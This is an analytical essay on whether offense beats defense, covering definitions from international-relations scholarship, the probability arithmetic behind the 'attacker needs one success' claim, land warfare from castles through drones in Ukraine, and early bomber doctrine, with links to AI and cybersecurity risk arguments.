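# Does offense beat defense? The historical record of the claim and its use in AI risk arguments

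## What it means to say that offense beats defense

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war, describes how costly or hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending against that attack, for a given goal and pair of opponents. Political scientists took it up in the late 1970s to explain why states fight more in some periods than in others, and people who work on computer security, biological weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed it. Offense dominance means that a given result costs the attacker less than it costs the defender to prevent it.

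Many arguments about AI risk rely on the concept of an offense-defense balance. If attackers have the advantage, giving everyone the same powerful tool is dangerous even when most people mean well, because the few who don't can do more harm than the rest can prevent. Wide access looks much safer if defenders have the advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the balance as "the relative advantage between attackers and defenders" and lists how to steer it toward safety as an open question.

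The usual reason for expecting attackers to win is that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender must succeed every time. This one-success argument is older than AI. In 1984 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed a hotel in Brighton, killing five people but not the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. The Irish Times' *Heavily infiltrated `Real IRA' needs to `get lucky' only once* quotes the group's statement afterwards: "we only have to be lucky once, you have to be lucky always."

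Security experts now make the same argument about computers. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an attacker needs a single vulnerability, while defenders must secure every asset and entry point, and this imbalance "has historically favored attackers". A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner did not intend. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, opens with nearly the same words about the imbalance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, uses the argument as one step toward concluding that AI may tilt cybersecurity further toward offense.

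### Four claims in one sentence

The trouble is that the sentence is true of plenty of situations in which nobody would call the attackers dominant. Shoplifters succeed every day, and shops stay open. A person who says that offense beats defense could mean any of these:

- Attacking is cheaper. The attacker spends less to get a result than the defender must spend to prevent it. This is offense dominance proper.
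- Some attack will eventually succeed. This is a claim about probability over many attempts, and costs do not come into it.
- The damage will be intolerable. Here the claim concerns how much harm one success does.
- Defense is futile. Effort spent on defending makes no difference worth having.

Defense can be much cheaper than attack and still let some attacks through. Suppose a country fires 100 missiles at a city, and the city's interceptors cost a tenth as much as the missiles and stop 95 of them. If the missiles carry ordinary explosives, the five that land damage the city but it carries on, and the interceptors have spared it 95 explosions. If they carry nuclear warheads, five may destroy about as much as a hundred would have, in which case the interceptors have prevented almost no damage, even though their cost relative to the missiles is the same.

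Writers on AI often conflate these readings. The *International AI Safety Report* says that harms become "more likely or more damaging" when the balance shifts toward offense. Likelihood and damage are separate quantities, and a defense can reduce one without changing the other. Backups, for instance, don't keep an intruder out, but they can make an intrusion much less damaging.

### How scholars define the balance

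The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the concept its modern form in a 1978 article on why states that want only safety still end up threatening one another. For Jervis, offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He split this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defensive forces to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait to be attacked.

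The answers can differ. For example, a dollar spent on fortification might offset several dollars spent on artillery, even though when two armies meet in the open, each does best by firing first.

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) openly uses the terms more loosely. He writes that conquest is almost never easier than defense, so he calls a period "offense dominant" when conquest is easier than usual, even if defending is still easier than attacking. He measures this by either the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a target with comparable resources, or the advantage in resources that an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest. If attackers normally need three times the defender's forces, an era in which they need only one and a half times could count as offense dominant by his definition. He also counts alliances and diplomacy among the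 things that set the balance, though most other definitions leave them out.

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, also writing in 1998, express the spending question as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. They work it out for a particular pair of states and assume that both use their forces as well as they can.

Jack Levy warned in 1984 that such definitions are not interchangeable. Authors had used the same term for the ease of taking territory, the character of weapons, relative spending and the incentive to strike first, and a hypothesis that makes sense under one meaning can be true by definition under another. For example, if a historian judges the balance in a given period by whether attackers got what they wanted, using that balance to predict that attackers will succeed is circular.

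Strict offense dominance is therefore a stronger claim than specialists in land war usually make. Someone who cites them to show that attackers have the advantage may be citing a finding only that attack had become easier.

### Relative advantage and plain strength

Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, distinguishes the offense-defense balance from how much states lose in war overall. Much of this literature confuses the two, and the same confusion appears in arguments about AI. The balance depends on how much better a state can expect to do by attacking its rival than by defending against the rival's attack, counting all losses and the odds of each outcome. An increase in this difference shifts the balance toward offense for that state, and a decrease shifts it toward defense. A wider stretch of sea between two countries reduces the difference. Better battlefield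 medicine, which saves soldiers on both sides, may not change it, even though it reduces the losses from war and perhaps makes war more likely.

The probability that the attacker wins is not a measure of whether offense beats defense, because it depends heavily on the balance of power, meaning which side has more resources or ability overall, whether it attacks or defends. For example, a heavyweight boxer's win over a flyweight isn't evidence that punching beats blocking.

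A state that masters a military innovation before its rivals gains power, which it can use to attack or to defend. Fearon's example is the tank. In the standard account, tanks gave offense the advantage in the 1930s, and few military leaders outside Germany noticed. Yet Cold War analysts thought that defense had the advantage in conventional fighting between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, even though both sides had many tanks. To explain this, Fearon asks how Germany would have done with the same tanks and methods if its enemies had attacked first. If it would have done just as well, then tanks made Germany stronger but barely changed the offense-defense balance.

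Fearon uses the same reasoning to answer Jonathan Shimshoni, who argued that technology cannot determine the balance because a creative commander can almost always engineer an advantage for the attack. Fearon replies that there are creative defenders too, and that the comparison has to include what they would come up with.

In computer security, it is easy to mistake a defender's weakness for an advantage of offense. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) concerns "trailing-edge" organizations, which have spent very little on security because they assumed that no attacker would bother with them. If a criminal gang breaks into such an organization, that shows only that the organization was weak. A better test of the balance between offense and defense would compare attackers and defenders with similar resources. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes an experiment of that kind, in which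 AI agents attacked and defended the same machines under the same conditions. When the researchers counted a defense as successful only if it also kept the service running, they found no statistically significant difference between how often agents defended and how often they broke in. The experiment was a contest, so it did not include real-world delays such as a hospital taking months to install a fix, but it does separate the difficulty of attacking and defending from differences in the two sides' resources.

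The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. If the company that the gang robbed was merely poorly defended, more money and better staff should help. If offense really is dominant, they help much less, because the attacker can cancel each new dollar of defense for less than a dollar.

The balance also depends on how well each side is assumed to choose its strategy. Glaser and Kaufmann want it judged with both sides using their best strategies. Fearon would let the purpose decide, using best strategies to assess a technology in general and actual deployments to assess a particular confrontation. These two measures can give opposite answers for years. The National Academies expect AI to favor attackers in the near term, and think it may shift the balance toward defenders over the longer term if investment and coordination hold up. Those forecasts are compatible because they cover different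 periods, and someone who quotes only one has narrowed the question to one period without saying so.

### The arithmetic of succeeding once

The one-success argument is at bottom a piece of probability. Suppose an attempt succeeds once in 1,000 times. Each attempt fails with probability 0.999, and 1,000 attempts all fail with probability 0.999^1000, which is about 37%. So the chance of at least one success is 63%. After 3,000 attempts it is 95%. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

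1 − (1 − p)^N

and this creeps toward certainty as N grows, however small p is.

That result depends on four assumptions. The attempts must be independent, so that one failure does not make the next more likely. The value of p must stay constant, which means that the defender learns nothing from the failures. The attacker must be able to keep trying without consequences that would make it stop. An intruder who needs the data before Friday, for example, loses if the defender holds out until then. Finally, a single success must be enough, whereas an intruder who wants to stay hidden inside a network for a year may have to break in again after every discovery.

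The calculation also treats an attempt as one event, but most attacks have several steps. The intruder has to get in, install something, avoid notice, reach the right machine and carry the data out, and each step can fail or give the intruder away. If an attack has six steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of passing each, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. Within a single attack, the slogan is therefore reversed, because the attacker has to succeed at every step and the defender has to stop only one. This assumes that the attacker can't skip or work around any step, and that passing one step does not make the next easier.

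Andrew Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, put the two halves together while working at the research organization RAND. For one attacker to succeed, all the defenses must fail; for the defender to succeed, all the attackers must fail. With n defenses that each fail with probability p, and N independent attackers, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − p^n)^N

Lohn's 2025 survey, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists "attackers only need one success" as an offensive advantage and "attackers must penetrate all defenses" as a defensive one.

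Under this formula, an attacker who must get past six defenses, each of which holds half the time, needs about 44 tries for an even chance of success. With twelve such defenses, the attacker needs about 2,800, so doubling the layers multiplies the required tries by about 64. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) concludes more generally that small additions to the number or quality of defenses can offset exponential growth in independent attacks.

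That is good news for defenders, but it does not show which side spends less. An automated attempt may cost a fraction of a cent. A layer of defense may slow down every employee every day, and Lohn notes that defenses may be hard to multiply because they get in the way of work. Whether six more layers are worth adding against roughly 2,800 more tries depends on what each layer and each try costs.

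It also matters whether defenses fail independently, and assuming that they do can make an attacker's chance of success look too low or too high. Defenses often fail together, because one stolen administrator's password can get an attacker past several of them. In his 2019 paper, Lohn models this with a factor that raises the chance of each further failure once the first defense has failed. If that factor is 1.5, getting past the first of the six steps raises an attacker's chance at each of the others from 50% to 75%, and the chance of passing all six rises from 1.6% to 12%. In the extreme case, there is no series of steps to get through. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, let attackers read users' private data directly from servers that had to be accessible to those users anyway, with little else in the way.

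Attacks also tend to fail together, because most mass attacks today repeat one technique. A target that withstands the first copy will usually withstand the rest, so 1,000 identical attempts may have little more chance of success than one. Lohn (2025) worries that AI could make each attempt different, which would make the formula fit real attacks better.

#### When failure has a price

The largest gap in the slogan is that it lets the attacker fail for free. Suppose that each failure carries a probability c of ending the attacker's campaign, through arrest, say, or exposure. Let V be the chance of ever succeeding. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the attacker survives with probability 1 − c and is back where it started, with the same chance V as before. So

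V = p + (1 − p)(1 − c)V

which gives

V = p / (p + (1 − p)c)

For the six-step chain, p is 1/64. If c, the chance that a failure ends the campaign, is 10%, the attacker has about a 14% chance of ever succeeding. With unlimited retries and no such risk, success would be certain. An attacker with one chance in 1,000 per attempt has about a 1% chance of ever succeeding at the same c. The outcome depends mainly on the ratio of p to c, and the six-step attacker has better than even odds only if c is below about 1.6%.

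The dissident republicans who carried on after the IRA's ceasefire had this problem. The Irish Times lists operations of theirs that failed over a few months: a mortar bomb at a barracks in Derry did not explode, soldiers defused a booby trap, a 1,000 lb landmine was found in time, and police intercepted a van bomb in County Fermanagh and arrested four men. The newspaper attributed the number of foiled attacks to informers. These groups lost people as well as bombs when attacks failed, and an informer who betrays one plot is in a good position to betray the next, so the attempts were not independent either.

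In other settings, c is close to zero. Someone using a home computer to search published source code for flaws can fail a million times without the eventual victim hearing of it. The one-success argument is probably strongest in this setting, at least for finding a flaw. Using the flaw against somebody brings back the risk of discovery.

The 14% also assumes that every failure sends the attacker back to the first step. If the attacker instead keeps its progress and only has to repeat the step it failed, its chance of passing each step before a failure ends the campaign is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 91%. Its chance of passing all six steps then rises from 14% to 56%.

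The other assumption is that there is only one attacker. If five independent groups each have a 14% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 52%. Ending one attacker's campaign protects the defender only to the extent that no one else takes that attacker's place.

Lohn's 2025 model accounts for both the number of attackers and their ability to learn. In his example, 100,000 attackers, who each remember what worked, face 15 defenses. Each defense takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. Although the attackers need only one success, the probability that any of them gets through undetected is under 5%. Doubling the number of defenses cuts that probability to about one in a hundred million. Some of the model's assumptions favor the defender, such as that each detection leads to the repair of everything the attacker had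 broken and that attackers do not tell one another what they have learned.

### What a past case can test

The arithmetic alone doesn't settle whether offense beats defense. Some attack will eventually succeed if the attacker can make endless, independent attempts and loses nothing by failing, but that conclusion weakens quickly when these conditions don't hold. How many steps a real attack has, how much the attacker loses by failing and how fast the defender repairs the damage are empirical questions, and the answers differ between a castle, a cipher and a virus.

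A historical case is evidence only if somebody made a definite prediction. For each case, we need to know who predicted what, what happened, and which reading of "offense beats defense" the outcome tests. The IRA's statement about luck, for example, was wrong if it predicted that the group would one day kill Thatcher, who left office in 1990 and died of a stroke in 2013. If it meant that some attack would get through, the five deaths at Brighton had already confirmed it. Neither fact shows whether the IRA used fewer resources on the bombings than the British state used to prevent them.

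## Land warfare from castles to drones

The idea of an offense-defense balance began with land war, but scholars disagree about the balance for most of land war's history. Jack Levy's 1984 article, which warned about mixed definitions, also surveyed how historians and political scientists had classified about eight centuries of fighting. For the 450 years from 1495 to 1945, he found agreement that offense was superior for 55 years and that defense was superior for at most 130. For the remaining years, at least 265, the balance was uncertain.

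Scholars therefore agree that attackers had the advantage on land in only about one year in eight, and that defenders had it in fewer than one in three. These scholars already knew how the battles had ended, while someone forecasting the effect of a new weapon has much less evidence.

### Castles, siege guns and Vauban

Some shifts between offense and defense are clear. A medieval castle let a small garrison hold out against a much larger army, because the besiegers had to camp outside for months and often ran out of food or money first. Hammes (2021), in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, attributes the long advantage of the defense to the cost and difficulty of capturing castles. Cannon were the key technology in ending that advantage, but they made little difference until rulers had governments and economies that could produce and sustain them.

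France had both by 1494, when Charles VIII took a train of mobile bronze guns into Italy. His army needed only eight hours to capture the fortress of Monte San Giovanni, which had reputedly once withstood a seven-year siege.

Tall, thin walls were easy targets for cannon, so Italian engineers began building low, thick ones packed with earth to absorb the shot. Angular bastions stuck out from the corners so the garrison's guns could sweep every stretch of wall. The historian Michael Howard, whom Fearon cites, thinks defense was dominant again by 1525, about thirty years after Charles's invasion. Vauban, the military engineer of Louis XIV, brought this kind of fortress to its peak in the late seventeenth century.

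Fearon explains that an invader who bypassed such a fortress either exposed his supply lines to its garrison or had to leave troops behind to watch it, which gave him fewer for the rest of the campaign. Besieging the fortress was slow and expensive. According to Howard, most generals thought themselves lucky to complete one or two successful sieges in a year.

Vauban was also very good at capturing fortresses, and his model timetable for a siege ended in surrender after 48 days. So a fortress would probably fall unless an army came to relieve it. Defense was still dominant, because each successful siege used up much of a campaigning season and won the attacker only one town. Frederick the Great complained that the most a prince could hope for was a small frontier city, or land that would not pay the interest on what it had cost.

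Rulers also had a financial reason to attack, even though fortresses made conquest hard. A king had to pay his army from the treasury while it stayed at home, but abroad it could live largely by plunder. Just before his war with Spain in 1667, Louis XIV remarked that it would be more convenient to thrust his army on Spanish lands than to keep feeding it at his subjects' expense.

The next big shift toward offense came more from politics than from gunnery. Eighteenth-century armies consisted largely of mercenaries and conscripted poor men, who deserted if their officers let them out of sight to look for food. The armies of revolutionary France were much larger and more loyal. Van Evera points out that they could leave a force at each border fortress and still have most of their men for the invasion, and could live off the land without mass desertion.

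Van Evera finds a similar change in ancient China after about 550 BCE, when mass infantry replaced chariots and siege engines improved. The number of independent Chinese states fell from two hundred in the eighth century BCE to seven in the late fifth and one in the late third. He calls this a clear measure of the growing power of offense. The decline is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a state that conquers its neighbors becomes stronger than those that remain, and its later victories may come from its size.

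### The cult of the offensive and 1914

Before the First World War, European generals greatly overestimated offense, a belief political scientists call the "cult of the offensive". Van Evera writes that all the European powers planned to attack at once, and that their soldiers persuaded politicians and the public that a decisive offensive would win the next war quickly. Joseph Joffre, the head of the French army, argued in 1913 for more soldiers on permanent duty because reservists would need three or four weeks to mobilize, and by then "the affair will already have been settled". French regulations of the same year recognized no law but the offensive. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia.

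Ivan Bloch, a financier from Warsaw, had warned in the 1890s that modern rifles would force armies to dig in and turn a great war into a long stalemate. Hammes thinks the Crimean, Boer and Russo-Japanese wars showed the same thing, and blames commanders for missing it.

Fearon suspects that critics of the generals of 1914 are judging them with hindsight. Most European wars of the previous century had been short, and decisive battles had settled them. Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks in 1866. Even the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 was ambiguous evidence for the strength of defense, because Japanese infantry attacked trenches and machine guns and won, though they lost enormous numbers of men. A general who expected a short war in 1914 was extrapolating from most of the wars he knew.

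The result was a disaster for the attackers. The French advanced into Lorraine and the Ardennes in August 1914, and about 27,000 of their soldiers died on the 22nd alone. The German offensive reached the river Marne and failed there. By the end of the year, trenches ran from the North Sea to Switzerland, and until 1918 attacks seldom moved them by more than a few miles. More than 19,000 British soldiers died on the first day of the Battle of the Somme in 1916.

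Both firepower and railroads helped defenders in trench warfare. Machine guns, fast-firing rifles and barbed wire made crossing open ground extremely deadly, but attackers often captured the first line of trenches. They then had to bring up reinforcements and guns on foot or by horse, over ground that their own shells had torn up, while the defenders' reserves came by train. An invader could rarely use the other side's railroads, because retreating troops destroyed the track and in some places the gauge differed. So defenders could usually close the gap before attackers could widen it.

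The advantage of defense was in holding territory, but attackers did not always lose more men. At Verdun in 1916, the Germans attacked and had somewhat fewer casualties than the French, who counterattacked repeatedly under heavy shelling. Both armies could suffer heavy casualties while the front line stayed in place.

Van Evera thinks the belief that offense had the advantage helped cause World War I. In July 1914 Russia and France mobilized early for fear of being caught unprepared, and German leaders thought they had to act before Russia grew too strong. Fearon objects that the same belief had coexisted with 24 years of peace among Europe's great powers. He suggests that it made leaders reluctant to start a war, because they expected the loser to lose everything, but also made them afraid to let the enemy move first once a crisis came.

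### The opposite mistake in the 1930s

After 1918, most observers outside Germany expected defense to win again. France spent heavily on the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along its German border, and the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued that defense had become even stronger. Van Evera thinks they were right until the late 1930s, when German officers worked out how to combine tanks and infantry into an effective attack. Many other German officers doubted it would work, but Hitler believed in it.

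Germany invaded France in May 1940. Its tanks came through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, crossed the river Meuse and reached the Channel coast about a week later, cutting off the best Allied troops. France signed an armistice in June. The Allies had more tanks than the Germans, but they had spread many of them among the infantry, and the French command had sent its main mobile reserve north toward the Netherlands. The Allies had no way to rush reserves into the gap, as defenders had done by rail in 1914–18.

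Tanks later had less success against defenders. In July 1943 the Germans attacked at Kursk, where the Soviet army had spent months laying mines and digging successive lines of defense, and the offensive failed in under two weeks. This supports Fearon's suspicion that Germany had better methods in 1940, an advantage that counts as part of the balance of power, and that the tank itself may have favored offense only slightly.

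The misjudgment of the 1930s, unlike that of 1914, was dangerous because it weakened the defenders. Van Evera argues that Britain, France and the Soviet Union were less alarmed by German expansion, and made less effort to combine against it, because they thought defense was strong. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, said in 1937 that Britain could not and should not fight another continental war as it had fought the last. In 1939 Britain sent four divisions to France, where 84 French divisions faced 103 German ones.

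### Does easy conquest bring more wars?

Political scientists' main theory about the balance is that easy conquest makes war more common, because it tempts aggressors and frightens everyone else into arming or striking first. Testing this requires determining whether offense or defense had the advantage in a given period, so the disagreement Levy documented is a serious problem.

Fearon proposes judging whether offense or defense is dominant by how wars between roughly equal opponents turn out. Long, indecisive wars indicate that defense is dominant, and short wars that end in crushing victories indicate that offense is. He compares the years 1648–1789 with 1815–1913. The median war involving a great power lasted four years in the earlier period and less than ten months in the later one. By this measure offense was stronger in the nineteenth century, and according to the standard theory war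 should have been more common. Yet great powers fought each other 20 times in the earlier period, about once every seven years, and only four times in the later one, about once every 25. Wars also became less deadly, with average battle deaths falling from 152,000 to 39,000.

His explanation is that decisive wars are frightening. Suppose that a ruler values controlling a share x of a region at √x, so that the first provinces matter more to him than the last. If war gives him everything or nothing with equal probability, its expected value is

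0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5

A guaranteed quarter of the region is worth the same to him, since √0.25 is also 0.5. He will accept any settlement that gives him more than 25%. Now suppose that a stalemate, which leaves him with half the region, is as likely as victory or defeat. The expected value of war rises to

(√1 + √0 + √0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.57

and he will hold out for at least 32%. If his rival thinks the same way, the settlements that both prefer to war shrink from anything between 25% and 75% to anything between 32% and 68%. Safer wars leave less room for a deal.

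Rulers had more to fear from war after Napoleon. According to Fearon, no great-power monarch between 1648 and the French Revolution lost the throne because of a war. He cites a study of 1815–1975 in which 44% of regimes that started and lost a war fell violently during the war or within three years of its end.

Van Evera replies that the argument is logically sound but that history offers very few examples of leaders who cited the strength of offense as a reason for caution. He has his own reading of the record since the eighteenth century, part of which is in this table:

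| Period | Military conditions favored | Leaders thought they favored | Diplomacy favored | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Defenders | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | Neither clearly | High |
| 1815–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Neither clearly | Defenders | Low |
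| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1919–45 | Attackers | Opinion divided | Attackers | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Neither clearly | Defenders | Low |

Van Evera combines the military and diplomatic columns and concludes that war is more common when conquest is easy, and far more common when leaders believe that it is. But this pattern comes mostly from the diplomatic column. The amount of war was low in exactly the three periods in which he thinks diplomacy favored defenders, while military conditions favored defenders both in peaceful periods and in the one that ended with the First World War. Fearon had already criticized Van Evera's earlier work for this, arguing that saying defensive diplomacy prevents war comes close to saying that states fight less when they act to avoid fighting. Van Evera also estimated the entries himself, knowing when the wars had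 happened.

Van Evera and Fearon disagree even about the peaceful decades after 1815. Van Evera argues that defense regained its advantage because conservative governments gave up mass armies. Fearon answers that rulers still knew how to raise such armies, so keeping small ones should have made a sudden attack more tempting.

Some evidence favors the theory. Long distances help defenders, and 59 of the 67 wars between states since 1815 in a standard dataset were between countries that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them, though neighbors also have more to quarrel about. Van Evera adds that Prussia and its successor Germany, which were exposed to attack, started more major wars than any other European power, while Britain, protected by the Channel, started none on its own. Fearon counts all wars, including colonial ones, and finds nearly the reverse. France fought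 22, Britain and Russia 19 each, and Germany fewer than half as many. He argues that Britain fought so often because its wars were far away and its enemies were unlikely to invade it.

Later statistical studies have not supported the theory. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-defense theory*, modeled the number of wars and lesser military disputes in the world over time. Their results cast doubt on the claim that shifts in the balance have an important effect, while other theories of international relations did have explanatory power. Nilsson (2012), in *Offense–Defense Balance, War Duration, and the Security Dilemma*, studied how long wars lasted and found that the wars of 1817–1992 did not fit the theory's expectations either. Gortzak and colleagues tested whether easy conquest causes war, so their null result leaves open how easy conquest was. A null result could also come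 from measuring the balance badly, since there is so much disagreement about the balance itself.

### The three-to-one rule

Soldiers have a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through. If that ratio held for whole wars between comparable armies, defense would be dominant in the strict sense.

Academics began disputing the rule in the 1980s, when analysts were arguing over whether NATO could stop a Soviet invasion of West Germany. John Mearsheimer used it to argue that NATO's prospects were better than most people thought. Joshua Epstein objected that attackers had won many battles with much smaller advantages, and that a fixed ratio ignores how fast each side loses men and whether the defender can give up ground to gain time. Mearsheimer answered that the rule applied at the points where the attacker tried to break through, not to an entire front.

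That restriction matters because equal armies can still produce a three-to-one attack. Suppose two armies of 100,000 face each other along 100 kilometers, with the defender spread evenly. The attacker can put 30,000 men on a 10-kilometer sector that 10,000 defend, and still have 70,000 to hold off 90,000 along the rest. How much the attack achieves depends on how soon the defender notices and how fast it can move reserves, which is why railroads mattered so much in 1914 and a misplaced reserve did in 1940.

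The ratio of forces that attackers need also determines how frightening small changes in relative strength are. Van Evera notes that if attackers need three to one, a rival that goes from half your strength to twice your strength still can't conquer you, but it can if they need only one and a half to one.

Because commanders choose when to attack, attackers can win often in the records of past battles without contradicting the rule. For example, commanders might have 100 opportunities to attack. In 80 of them, the sides are equal and an attack would succeed 30% of the time. In the other 20, the attacker has a three-to-one advantage and would succeed 75% of the time. If commanders attack only in those 20 cases, attackers will win 75% of the recorded battles. If they attacked in all 100, they would win 39.

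The same thing seems to happen with whole wars. In figures that Fearon cites, great powers that started wars won slightly more than half of them before 1800, 73.6% in the nineteenth century and 66.7% between 1900 and 1991. He takes the increase as a sign that leaders had become pickier about which wars to start. We can't infer from these percentages how well an average state would have done by attacking an average neighbor.

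### How armies use their weapons

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks most of this debate has put too much weight on technology. According to the Dupuy Institute, which studies combat data, he disagrees both with theorists who ask whether an era's weapons favor attackers or defenders in general and with those who compare one side's weapons with the other's. Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) adds what he calls force employment, the doctrine by which armies use their troops and weapons in battle, and gives it as big a role in deciding outcomes as numbers or technology.

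Biddle's argument starts from the firepower of 1914. An army that moves in the open will be destroyed, so soldiers have to spread out, move between cover in small groups, and use artillery to keep the enemy's heads down while they move. Defenders have to hide, hold several lines one behind another, and keep troops in reserve. Biddle calls these methods the "modern system". They are difficult to learn, and an army that masters them can survive far more firepower than one that hasn't.

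Two of his cases go against what technology alone would predict, because the attack with the weaker weapons did better. In March 1918, when tanks still played little part in the German army, German infantry using these methods broke through British lines and advanced about 40 miles. In July 1944, near Caen in France, the British attacked with hundreds of tanks and control of the air. They ran into a deep German defense, gained about seven miles and lost several hundred tanks.

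Biddle concludes that people habitually overrate new weapons. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* repeats his list of six inventions for which military thinkers initially overestimated the effect on war: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the airplane, strategic bombing and the atomic bomb.

Biddle's view makes the balance harder to use for prediction, because nobody knows for certain how well an army has mastered its methods until it fights. Technology still matters in his account. Without machine guns and modern artillery, armies would not have needed the modern system, and a weapon that finds soldiers behind cover could undo some of the system's benefits.

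### Drones in Ukraine

Drones might be that weapon. Before 2022, many people thought drones favored attackers, largely because Azerbaijan had used them to destroy Armenian tanks and air defenses in the 2020 war. In October 2021, Hammes predicted that they would favor defenders. He argued that cheap sensors, satellites and drones would let defenders watch the battlefield from hidden positions, while attackers would have to move and so reveal themselves. A defender might launch hundreds or even thousands of exploding drones at a single attacking brigade. He thought Azerbaijan had succeeded because it attacked with modern weapons and methods while Armenia still relied on those of the twentieth century.

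Antonio Calcara and four colleagues argued in 2022 that drones had neither tilted the balance toward offense nor revolutionized war. They studied drones in Libya, Syria and the war between Azerbaijan and Armenia, and found that the drones were vulnerable to air defenses and electronic jamming and depended on support from other forces.

The first two years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine fit Biddle's theory quite well. In September 2022 the Ukrainians attacked thin Russian defenses near Kharkiv and retook thousands of square kilometers within about two weeks. In the summer of 2023 they attacked deep minefields and trenches in the south and gained no more than about ten miles. Both sides had drones throughout. Biddle (2023) called the changes evolutionary in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*. According to a summary by SIWPS, a research institute at Columbia,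 his longer article that year argued that both armies had adapted in ways that greatly reduced the effect of new equipment, and that the results looked more like those of the world wars.

By late 2026 drones had changed the front much more than that. *Seven Days Inside the Killzone*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes a "kill zone" in the Donetsk region dominated by Russian glide bombs, ground robots and small explosive drones. Pilots steer the drones remotely by video, which fits Hammes's forecast that defenders would fight far from their weapons. Russian infantry there no longer routinely attacks in large columns. In November, *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes* (Vivdych, 2026) reported a Ukrainian brigade's account of Russian soldiers trying to slip through in groups of two to four.

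Biddle's theory would predict such tiny groups, since spreading out is the standard answer to more firepower. But four men who get through can't do much with the opening. They can hide in a cellar and wait for others, who have to cross the same ground. This is close to the problem of 1916, when attackers could enter a position but couldn't reinforce it quickly enough.

Russia had a sixth consecutive net loss of territory in the last week of November, according to *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026), a newsletter that measures the front each week. The newsletter put the probability that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had run its course at 80–95%, although Russian troops were still taking ground in places. Vivdych reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, expects a new Russian push in the winter.

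Hammes therefore looks right about tactics, at least so far. Russia's losses of men and equipment and Ukraine's foreign support also affect how fast the front moves, which makes the effect of drones hard to isolate. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, credits drones, missiles and satellite surveillance with shifting the advantage back to defenders, but it also considers drones key to Ukraine's successful attacks in the autumn of 2022. Calcara and his colleagues were right that drones would not give attackers the advantage, but they seem to have underestimated how much drones would change warfare, perhaps because they mostly studied larger, more expensive aircraft than the small drones that now make it so dangerous to move near the front.

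Hammes's political forecast was much less accurate. He expected stronger defense to deter aggression, and four months before the invasion he called a Russian attack on Eastern Europe "highly unlikely". His article also warned that leaders who misjudge the balance start wars they expect to be short, which was a better guide to what happened. Strong defense has also helped Russia keep the large part of Ukraine it holds, because Ukrainian troops who try to retake it have to cross a kill zone too.

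Far behind the front, attackers have had more success. Ukraine had damaged the Kerch bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea, three times without lasting effect before it brought down a span of the road bridge in November 2026. According to Hill (2026), in *Ukraine Update*, a pro-Ukrainian newsletter, the Ukrainians spent weeks destroying the area's radars, jammers and air defenses, then sent waves of drones and missiles over two nights. Calcara's group would have expected drones to succeed this way, with a lot of help and against defenses that other attacks had already worn down. The bridge was also an easier target because it could not be moved or hidden.

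## Bomber aircraft and nuclear missiles

An army has to cross ground that the other side can fortify, but an aircraft can fly over it. The Italian general Giulio Douhet built a theory of war on that difference in *The Command of the Air* (1921). He accepted that modern firearms favored defense, and he thought the generals of 1914 should have seen it. In his example, a soldier behind barbed wire has one minute to shoot at attackers in the open. If his gun fires one shot a minute, it takes two attackers for one to reach him. If it fires 30, it takes 31. But Douhet thought nobody on the ground could interfere with a plane in flight, so the strongest army in the Alps would not keep a determined enemy from bombing Italy's cities. He expected the bombers to carry poison gas as well as explosives, and possibly disease.

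Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister who would hold the office again from 1935, told the British House of Commons on 10 November 1932 that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombing: "The bomber will always get through" (Baldwin 1932, *A Fear for the Future*). He argued that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so a city's defenders would have to divide the air around it into sectors of ten to hundreds of cubic miles. He asked his listeners to imagine 100 cubic miles filled with cloud and fog, and to work out how many planes it would take to have much chance of catching a bomber there.

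Defenders also had very little time. Baldwin warned that an enemy could bomb any town within reach of an airfield in the first five minutes of a war. According to *The Bomber Will Always Get Through*, from the podcast The History of the Twentieth Century, large aircraft of the period flew almost as fast as fighters, and one or two fighters could do little against hundreds of bombers. Without early warning, fighters on the ground would take off too late, and no country could afford to keep enough in the air around the clock.

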